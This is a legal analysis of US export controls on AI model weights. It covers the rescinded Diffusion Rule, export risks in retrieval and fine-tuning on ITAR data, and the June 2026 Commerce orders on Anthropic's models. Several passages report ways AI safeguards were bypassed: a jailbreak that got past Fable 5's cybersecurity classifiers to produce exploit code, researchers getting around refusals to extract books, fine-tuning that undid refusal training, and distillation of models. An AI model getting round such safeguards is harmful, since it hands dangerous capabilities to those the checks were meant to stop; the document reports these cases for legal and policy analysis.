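| 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | No, the total is below 10^26 |
| 1.8 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes |

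The second and third rows describe the same private model. It is controlled at first, but someone else then publishes a much stronger open model, which raises the reference figure from 8 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The private model is then no longer controlled, even though the company has done nothing to it.

In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the limit in the regulation, which is what binds exporters, is 2.5 × 10^25. The mistake is probably in the explanation, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of 10^26. Separately, data centers that BIS had approved to receive advanced chips could fine-tune a controlled closed model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train that model.

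Ordinary fine-tuning fell far below these limits. By the 6ND formula, training a trillion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of a company's own documents takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/400 of 2.5 × 10^25. A manufacturer that fine-tuned an open model on its engineering files would therefore not have created a 4E091 item. If those files contained controlled information, the weights could raise a separate question unrelated to the compute thresholds.

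### Red flag 28

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", signs that a transaction may end in a violation. An exporter who sees one is expected to ask questions, and one who ignores it will find it hard to claim ignorance later, though a red flag does not itself require a license. The Diffusion Rule added a twenty-eighth red flag, for companies that rent out computing power.

Suppose a company based in São Paulo has a Delaware subsidiary that rents chips in a Texas data center and trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. When the cloud provider gives the subsidiary the finished weights, this is not an export, because the subsidiary is a US company and the file stays in the United States. If the subsidiary then sends the weights to its parent in Brazil, that is an export, and it would have needed a license, which BIS would presumably have refused.

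Under red flag 28, the provider was to act before this happened. If it helped train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered outside the 19 listed places, or whose ultimate parent was, it was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any required license or tell the customer to do so. BIS warned that the provider might otherwise have "aided and abetted" a violation. BIS's explanation mentioned only US subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the red flag covered any customer with a headquarters outside the list.

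This is a clear change from the 2009 cloud opinion, in which BIS said that a provider was not the exporter of its customers' data and did not have to ask their nationality. The two positions are compatible, since a company can help with a violation without being the exporter. But for very large training runs, a provider could no longer rely on the 2009 opinion to know as little as possible about its customers.

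The provider could have estimated the size of a run from the number of chips and the hours of use, but it would have had more trouble applying the counting rule for generated data. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations would look safely small to the provider, but it would produce controlled weights if enough of the data came from one large closed model, and only the customer would know where the data came from.

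### Using a hosted model without receiving its weights

BIS addressed such use and did not restrict it. It said that its focus on where weights are stored would allow continued worldwide access to even the most advanced models through applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". It saw this access as a way to spread the benefits of AI while limiting the risks. An engineer in Jakarta could therefore send prompts to a controlled model in Virginia without a license under 4E091, although he could not have received the weights.

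The agency likewise stated that its guidelines for approved data centers abroad did not prohibit giving customers API access to models or renting them chips to run models. BIS added that this would change only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

A US provider that wanted to serve Indian customers from its own data center in Mumbai had to export the weights there. License Exception AIA would have allowed this because the provider was headquartered in the United States, as long as the data center met the security conditions. The Indian customers could then use the model but not copy it.

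BIS did not change the EAR's encryption exclusion, so a developer could probably have stored a properly encrypted backup of its weights in India without this counting as an export, provided that only the developer held the keys. The exclusion was very unlikely to cover running the model there.

BIS's position on access applied only to the license requirements in this rule. BIS did not decide whether a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology, and it did not rule out restricting access by other means. The Commerce Department imposed such a restriction in June 2026.

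### From announcement to rescission

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before its publication in the Federal Register. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and until January 15, 2026 to meet the main security conditions for storing weights. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

BIS's announcement did not amend the regulations, so ECCN 4E091 stayed on the Commerce Control List. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes uncertainty in this period about which parts of the rule were still valid, particularly those that had codified earlier BIS guidance. A developer that sent covered weights to India in the summer of 2025 without a license or exception would have broken a rule that was still in the regulations, though BIS had said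 it would not enforce it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the Diffusion Rule with its interim final rule on remote access to chips, which it filed for public inspection on November 16, 2026. The interim rule took effect on publication, on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster, it removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, but kept one license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Some commentary dates the rescission to May 2025, when it was announced.

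Red flag 28 also lost its purpose at the same time, because it applied only to models that 4E091 covered. Closed weights now have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List. Unless another entry covers them, they are EAR99, and a US developer can send them to most countries without a license. BIS can still restrict them based on who will receive them or how they will be used, or by writing to a particular developer.

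## Fine-tuning and document search on controlled data

Even without an entry of their own, a model's weights might be controlled because of the text a company trained them on.

A company in Connecticut makes the actuators that move a missile's fins. It owns thousands of drawings, test reports and repair manuals, most of which are ITAR technical data and the rest technology under the EAR. The company wants its engineers to be able to ask a hosted model questions about these documents. It could use retrieval, in which software finds passages relevant to each question and passes them to the model, or it could fine-tune the model by training it further on the documents. One of the engineers is an Indian citizen on a work visa. She works on the company's civilian products, and the company has no license to show her missile data.

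### Document search

To set up retrieval, software cuts the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. These lists are stored in an index. When an engineer asks what clearance an output shaft needs, the software converts her question into numbers the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt. The model writes its answer from those passages, often with a link to the source. The weights do not change, and the documents remain separate files.

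If the answer shows the Indian engineer a passage from a missile manual, the company has made a deemed export to India, just as if she had opened the manual herself. A paraphrase has the same effect because it still reveals the clearance.

The company can prevent this by enforcing access rights for each document. Most archives already record who may open each file. The retrieval software can attach that record to every passage and discard the passages a user may not open before sending the rest to the model. The Indian engineer then gets an answer drawn from the civilian manuals, or no answer.

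If the software searches every document and only hides links to the restricted ones, the model may repeat details from a manual the user cannot open. The same thing happens if the search tool reads the archive through a single administrator account, because the archive then checks the administrator's rights instead of the user's. Access rights also have to reflect export status. Many archives group users by department or project, which does not show whether someone is a foreign person.

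Per-document access rights also help the company comply with the ITAR's rule on passwords, because the engineer's login then opens only the civilian documents in the index.

### The numbers in the index

Although embeddings look meaningless, researchers have shown that some of the original text can be recovered from them. A company that stores embeddings of controlled documents abroad, or lets foreign technicians manage them, may therefore be exporting controlled data.

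*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapts vec2text, a 2023 method for reconstructing text from its embedding. One model guesses the text. The software then embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct it, for up to five rounds. Training both models against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. Elaasar and Lopes then tried to rebuild 800 short texts in each of five categories. For the OpenAI model, they recovered 24.5 percent of general instructions and 47.4 percent of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. For a model from the French company Mistral, the figures were 18.5 and 31.6 percent.

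These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long. A passage in a search index is usually much longer, but its embedding has the same number of values, so exact recovery would probably be harder. Elaasar and Lopes also did not measure how often numbers were recovered correctly. This matters for engineering data, where a reconstructed sentence is of limited use if it gives the wrong clearance between parts.

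The attacker needs little access or data. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published methods and finds that all of them require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a correction model that works on embedding models it was never trained on, including ones released later.

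The encryption exclusions do not cover embeddings, because an embedding has no key and meets no encryption standard. The State Department refused to accept even tokenization, which does have a key. Each embedding corresponds to one particular passage, and researchers have published ways to reverse it, which weakens the argument that the numbers reveal nothing on inspection. The safer course is to give the index the same protection as the documents. Most companies have to do this anyway, because a retrieval system normally stores the original passages beside their embeddings to give to the model.

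### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a model, the company prepares examples, such as questions and answers drawn from its manuals. Software runs them through the model and adjusts the weights so that the right text becomes more likely. It usually makes several passes through the whole set, called epochs. Many services leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. The provider of a hosted model normally keeps this file and gives the company access to the adapted model.

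An export can happen before training starts. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) points out that AI companies often employ people outside the United States to label training data. If the actuator company sends its manuals to a contractor in Manila who turns them into questions and answers, it exports them to the Philippines.

After training, the Indian engineer can ask the adapted model the same question about the shaft. If the answer gives her the missile clearance, the company has made a deemed export, as it would have with retrieval. But the software has no passage to discard, because the answer comes from weights that all users share. The company can train the model to refuse questions about missiles, but it cannot attach access rights to what the model has learned.

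It is harder to say whether the adapter is itself controlled information. If it is, sending it to the company's office in Britain would be an export even if nobody there used it. The answer depends partly on how much of the training text someone can extract from the adapter.

### What fine-tuned models retain

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned open models of 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 samples for up to eight epochs. They gave each model the first 12 to 20 tokens of a passage from a training sample and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly. The rate of exact matches was 12 percent for a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 26 percent for the largest. Much of this memorization happened in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best performance,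 so a company that stops training when the results look good may still have a model that has memorized some of its training data.

They reduced the rate for the largest model to about 7 percent by penalizing it during training for becoming too confident about particular phrases, though this somewhat reduced performance. They tested only the model's most likely continuation, so other ways of asking might have recovered more. Medical text, which they describe as highly templated and repetitive, was among the types most at risk, and repair manuals are similarly repetitive.

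Some of this text might have been in the models' original training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) avoids this problem by using invented documents. After enough epochs on a mix of these documents and ordinary web text, the strongest models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of every invented one.

Repetition within the training set greatly increases how much of the data a fine-tuned model reproduces. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained four small models for three epochs. They then prompted each model with the text that came just before an address or number. Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B completed 16 percent of the items that appeared 5 times per epoch, 64 percent of those that appeared 10 times and 95 percent of those that appeared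 20 times. Google's Gemma-3-1B completed almost none at 10 repetitions and 62 percent at 50.

Like a phone number, a part number or a torque setting is a short, exact string, and a manual may repeat it on dozens of pages and in every revision. The comparison is limited, though, because the models had only one to two billion parameters and the researchers had trained them on a task that required them to output personal details.

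Noor and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. None of 9,600 attempts then recovered an item. But LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 79 to 47 percent, and they warn that finding no extraction does not prove it impossible. They also found that statistical tests for memorization did not reliably predict which items a model would reproduce, so a company that wants to know what its adapted model will reveal has to prompt it directly.

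### What production models retain

Large commercial models can also reproduce long texts from their original training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. In one run for each model, they recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

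These results are weak evidence of how much a model would retain from a single repair manual. A famous novel probably appears many times in a model's training data, and the researchers had a copy to start from and compare against. If a provider trained its next general model on the actuator company's uploads, the manual would be one document among trillions of tokens, and the model would probably retain much less of it.

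Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it appeared to have lost. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books outside the fine-tuning set. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no stretch longer than 26 words. Afterward, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, with single stretches of more than 460 words. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels led to the reproduction of text by more than 30 unrelated authors, while training on machine-written stories led to very little.

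The headline percentages come from a lenient measure that counts any match of five words or more across 100 attempts per excerpt. When the models had trained on a different author, about three quarters of the matched text came from stretches of fewer than ten words. Even so, the study suggests that relying on refusals is risky. If the Connecticut company trains its adapted model not to discuss missiles, later fine-tuning on harmless material might undo that training.

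A model can give an answer that matches its training data without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model may copy text from the prompt or predict it, and argues that researchers should compare the result with similar text the model never trained on. The actuator company can ask the model from before fine-tuning the same questions. If that model also gives the right clearance, the fine-tuning is probably not the source.

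Tests for verbatim copying can also understate the problem for export purposes. They would miss a model that gives the correct clearance in a new sentence, even though that output would reveal technical data.

### Whether the adapted weights are controlled

The case for control starts with the scope of both regimes, which cover information regardless of its form. The ITAR's definition of a defense article, as reproduced on the trade-regulation site CustomsMobile, includes "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data". The drafters presumably meant physical models, but "other items" is broad enough to include a file that outputs a missile manual when prompted. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes weights as essentially the "knowledge" of a model. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* says that weights may be controlled "if they reflect controlled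 system characteristics or operational capabilities". It mainly discusses AI built for weapons, but its reasoning that classification depends on informational content, not file type, also applies to a model that answers repair questions.

The encryption exclusions also support this side. Nobody can read an encrypted drawing without the key, but BIS and the State Department still thought they needed a special rule to let companies send one abroad. That suggests a file can contain controlled information even if looking at it reveals nothing.

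The main argument against controlling the weights of a fine-tuned model is that they hold only traces of the training documents, mixed with everything else the model has learned, whereas an encrypted file contains the whole drawing and a key restores it exactly. Someone who has the adapter may recover the right clearance for a part, a wrong one or nothing, and cannot tell which without the original manual. An engineer who has read the manuals also remembers parts of them, but she does not export them by flying to London unless she tells someone there what she remembers. On this view, the law should control what the model writes but not its weights.

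An adapter differs from an engineer's memory because a company can copy the adapter. Whoever receives it can query it indefinitely, with no employer to stop them.

Copyright law raises a similar question about whether a model's weights contain its training data. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court found that text memorized in a model's weights can be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when they wrote. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Neither the ruling nor the statement binds an export regulator, and export law controls information itself, while copyright protects only its expression.

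The case for treating an adapter as controlled is strong when a few ordinary questions bring out values from a controlled drawing, because the adapter then works much like a compressed copy of the drawing. The case is weak when the company trained it with one pass over a large mixed collection and careful testing recovers no controlled data. The definitions do not set a line between these two cases.

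### Mixtures

Most adapted models would combine a little controlled information with much more that is uncontrolled. Under the EAR's de minimis rule, a foreign-made item that contains only a small share of controlled US content can fall outside the regulations. BIS's *Part 734* sets the limit at 25 percent of the item's value for most destinations and 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned ones, such as Iran.

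The rule does not help the company in Connecticut, because it covers only foreign-made items, and everything in the United States is subject to the EAR. It could matter if the British office fine-tuned a French open model in Britain, though the company would first need any license required to send its drawings there. If the US drawings were worth $150,000 and the adapted model $1 million, the US share would be 15 percent, so the office could send the model to Brazil without regard to the EAR, but not to Iran.

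Those values would be hard to establish. Nobody sells the drawings separately, and the adapted model may have no market price. Steptoe notes a similar difficulty with a model's answers, since it may be unclear which pieces of training data produced them. For technology, the exporter must also send BIS a one-time report explaining its valuation and wait thirty days before relying on the rule.

Some technology has no de minimis level, including certain technology for gas turbine engines and, when the destination is a D:5 country such as China, most military items that the EAR covers. A defense supplier is more likely than most companies to own such data.

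The calculation also depends on whether weights are technology or software, which BIS never fully explained. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* says that technology used to design or produce foreign-made software does not count as part of that software. If the weights are software, the British office could argue that its model contains no US technology, even if the model can reproduce US drawings. BIS would probably answer that weights are technology, as it classified them in 2025. The EAR also says that US-origin technology keeps its origin when someone abroad redraws, consults or commingles it. A drawing that the model reproduces would therefore probably still be US technology, however the weights are classified.

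The ITAR has no de minimis rule. As Stony Brook University explains, building a Munitions List article into a larger article brings the larger one under the ITAR. This approach suits hardware, where the controlled part is still there and an inspector can find it. The definitions leave open whether a manual is "in" a set of model weights in the same sense. If it is, training on one missile manual among ten thousand civilian ones would be enough to bring the weights under the ITAR, even if testers recovered only 1 percent of the training text.

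Neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have published guidance on whether weights trained on controlled information are controlled. The actuator company could ask DDTC for an advisory opinion. Leeds compares such an opinion to a customs ruling in *Advisory Opinions From DDTC*. Friling Law recommends a commodity jurisdiction request when it is unclear whether an item falls under the ITAR or the EAR.

### Control by content and control by compute

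The Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations measured the computation used to train a model, whereas a content-based control would depend on what the model had learned.

A compute threshold and a rule based on a model's contents would cover very different models. Noor and colleagues trained on about 83,000 examples for three epochs. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, fine-tuning a model with one billion parameters would take only about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, tens of millions of times below the threshold of 10^26. Such a model could still reproduce the sensitive details that appeared most often in its training data. A model trained with 10^26 operations on public text would have been controlled even if it contained no secrets.

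A control based on computation is much easier to check than one based on content, because a cloud provider can estimate computation without knowing anything about the training data. If the control depends on content, only the company that chose the documents knows whether the adapter is sensitive, and a buyer or customs officer could not tell by examining the file. Whether it is sensitive can also change, for example if the government approves a manual for public release.

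### Who may host, download and query the model

Given the uncertainty, the cautious approach is to treat an adapter as if it contained the most sensitive document in its training set.

The company should therefore use a US provider with US servers, and no foreign staff should be able to open the training files, the index or the adapter. A provider may copy an adapter to whichever data center has spare chips, so a contract that keeps prompts in the United States should cover the adapter too. The contract should also forbid the provider from training its general models on the files, because the company could not control who used those models. Alternatively, the company can run an open model on its own machines.

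Only people authorized to receive every document in the training set should download the adapter. That excludes the Indian engineer and, unless a license covers it, the British office. Posting the file online would not solve the problem. Friling Law warns that the ITAR's public domain exception is narrow and that an improper disclosure may itself be a violation.

In practice, the two methods differ most in who can safely query them. The whole staff can use a retrieval system if its document permissions work, while a model fine-tuned on missile manuals is safe only for people who may read all of them. The company can test the fine-tuned model before opening it to others, but because civil liability is strict, a good test result would not excuse a later disclosure. This comparison also assumes that querying a model is not in itself an export. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took the position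 that querying two Anthropic models was an export, which Mayer Brown (2026) calls novel.

The company can get most of the benefit of both methods by fine-tuning only on uncontrolled text, such as its civilian manuals and report templates, and keeping the missile documents in a searchable index. If the Indian engineer later gets a green card, the company can give her access to the missile manuals by changing her access rights. If it finds a controlled drawing filed among the civilian ones, it can delete the drawing from the index the same day. Reliably removing the drawing from fine-tuned weights would probably require retraining the adapter without it.

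## Access treated as an export: the June 2026 orders on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive two of its newest models. Customers of a hosted model do not receive it in the ordinary sense, and none of BIS's opinions on cloud computing had treated using a program on someone else's server as an export of it. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later and has not published a legal explanation for it.

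### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

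Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Bloomberg published it on June 16, so lawyers writing before then had to rely on Anthropic's description. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a license before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

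According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the requirement covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person on US soil. It therefore applied to Anthropic's engineers on work visas.

US citizens and green-card holders needed no license, but Anthropic could not identify them among its users. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online. HSF Kramer also reports that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

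### Is-informed letters

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which BIS sends to tell one company that it needs a license for stated transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment, and BIS does not publish the letter. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to US makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). HSF Kramer mentions letters to Nvidia in 2025 about its sales to China.

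Those letters concerned physical products going to a known destination. A private letter makes sense when a shipment is about to leave and a public rule would come too late or alert the buyer. Secrecy had little value for a widely used model, since its users noticed the shutdown within hours.

The letters also bypass the review that the State, Defense and Energy Departments give license applications. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not have to, S&P Global reports. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

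### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop the model when a request looks like a harmful cybersecurity task. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around these safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

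The government's version comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said, according to Rozenshtein, that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By this account, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reports the administration's view that the company did not respond seriously. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the assessing.

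Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which it said were minor and already known. It argued that recalling the model was disproportionate and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

By June 30 Anthropic had compared several models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

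Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two, and anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could check it. The government has published neither the Amazon report nor its own evaluation. If the comparisons are right, the jailbreak gave a foreign intelligence service nothing it could not get from Kimi K2.7.

However, the comparisons cover only what this one jailbreak produced. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter. Officials who saw one blocked task get through could reasonably have worried that others might too. Anthropic responded that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

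Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not obviously explain a control on Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) gives another reason. US officials were concerned that some of those partners had close links to China, and reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind.

Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to catch jailbreaks and investigate attacks. An engineer who pastes a controlled drawing into Fable 5 therefore cannot assume that Anthropic keeps no log of it.

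### From partial exemption to withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which applied only to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide it to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

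The exemption shows that the June 12 requirement reached further in practice than its terms. A company organized in the United States is not a foreign person, so the first letter required a license only for its foreign employees. Anthropic could in theory have restored the models to any US company that limited access to US persons. Instead it waited for the government to approve customers, and the annex became the list of who could use the model.

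For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards.

Lutnick's third letter, dated June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on July 1.

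Anthropic said it had promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government testing. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

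Anthropic no longer needs an export license, so the government enforces these promises through the threat of another letter, not through license conditions.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited one statute and one regulation. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, another Reuters report, says he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. His warning restated the regulation's test, and he gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review notes he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

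The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. Commerce can impose interim controls, such as telling a person that they need a license.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had gone through this kind of process before restricting the models. Commerce could not have done so for these two models in three days. It might argue that an earlier process was enough, because BIS asked for public comment in 2018 on a list of emerging technologies that included AI, but that would be a weak basis for controlling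 one company's products eight years later.

The regulation, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, requires no such process. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports, reexports or transfers when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, including items not on the Commerce Control List. Commerce did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, which was unenforced and did not restrict access through an API.

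Commerce may have cited both the statute and the regulation because each covers a gap in the other. The statute can apply to any country but depends on a formal identification. The regulation takes effect immediately but applies only to the military intelligence services of a few countries, while the letter covered people such as a teacher in Norway or a pharmacist in Peru. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

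Commerce does have an argument for the orders' wide reach. Because anyone on the internet can use a hosted model, a license requirement for China alone would have been easy to evade. Military intelligence officers can open an account in another country's name or use a front company in a friendly country, and a provider that cannot verify nationality is unlikely to notice. Smugglers also divert chips through third countries.

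That argument justifies too much, though, because it would let BIS call every export worldwide "specific" on the grounds that any of them might be diverted, and the word would then not limit its power. The letter also did not restrict US citizens, although they can pass a model's answers to a foreign intelligence service just as easily, as the R Street Institute, a think tank, notes. It treated Anthropic's British and Canadian researchers, whom the company had vetted, the same as anonymous account holders.

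### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

Both grounds give Commerce power over exports, reexports and transfers within a country, but neither expressly includes using a model among these. The June 12 sentence referred to exporting the models and did not mention access. Lutnick's second letter made clear that he meant access too, because he described the exemption as permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5.

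Mayer Brown observes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. If the model is the item, the legal requirements depend on where the user is.

For a user in Toronto, there is an export only if the item leaves the United States. The answer goes to Canada, but the weights, the architecture and the code that runs them stay on the server. BIS considered online software in 2014 and found no export of the software on those facts.

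A Canadian user's access in Texas is a deemed export only if it releases technology to that user. Someone who reads an answer about contract law learns nothing about how Anthropic built the model, so the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model's technology.

The essay also relies on BIS's 2016 statement that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The comparison is inexact because BIS had in mind someone who could open a file but does not, while a Fable 5 customer actually uses the model. But the customer has even less access to the technology than the person in BIS's example, since the customer cannot open the weights. The principle behind BIS's statement, that a release has to reveal the technology, is the stronger argument.

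The deemed export rule excludes object code, although a foreign engineer who has a compiled program can take it apart and try to work out the source code. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the much more remote possibility of working out a model from its answers should not make access to the model a release either. This argument covers only users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Whether weights count as object code is a separate dispute that hardly matters for customers who never receive the weights.

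Commerce could answer that its cloud opinions and the 2016 preamble are not regulations, and that each opinion covers only the facts one company described. An agency may change its position, but a company that has relied on the opinions for years would still expect Commerce to announce the change to everyone. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had left all three opinions on its website.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that many members thought BIS did not have it. The bill is weaker evidence than critics suggest, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency may already have, and courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from bills that have not become law.

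The June 12 letter had a much stronger legal basis as applied to Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. Copying weights to a foreign engineer's computer probably releases technology, or at least transfers it. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights might have barred the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. A letter limited to weights would also not have restricted public use of Fable 5.

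### Distillation and dangerous abilities

Commerce has not defended its reading in public, so its best case has to be assembled from others' suggestions. The most interesting part concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model picks up much of the stronger model's ability, although the developer never sees the stronger model's weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way.

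On this view, a hosted model differs from older online software because access to it reveals the model, even if nobody opens a file. A customer who collects enough of a model's answers has the material to build something like it, whereas a customer who uses an accounting program on someone else's server can't rebuild the program from the tax returns it produces.

The theory fits some users much better than others. A laboratory that runs millions of coordinated queries may be copying something valuable, but a lawyer in Montreal who wants a summary of a lease is not. A license requirement that starts with the first prompt treats both alike. A control aimed at distillation would limit very large volumes of queries or name the laboratories believed to be distilling the models.

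BIS also knew about this kind of copying when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which counted the computation used to generate training data but did not restrict customers' access to hosted models. Commerce would have to explain why training on a model's answers affected only the developer's computation total in January 2025 but made every answer an export in June 2026.

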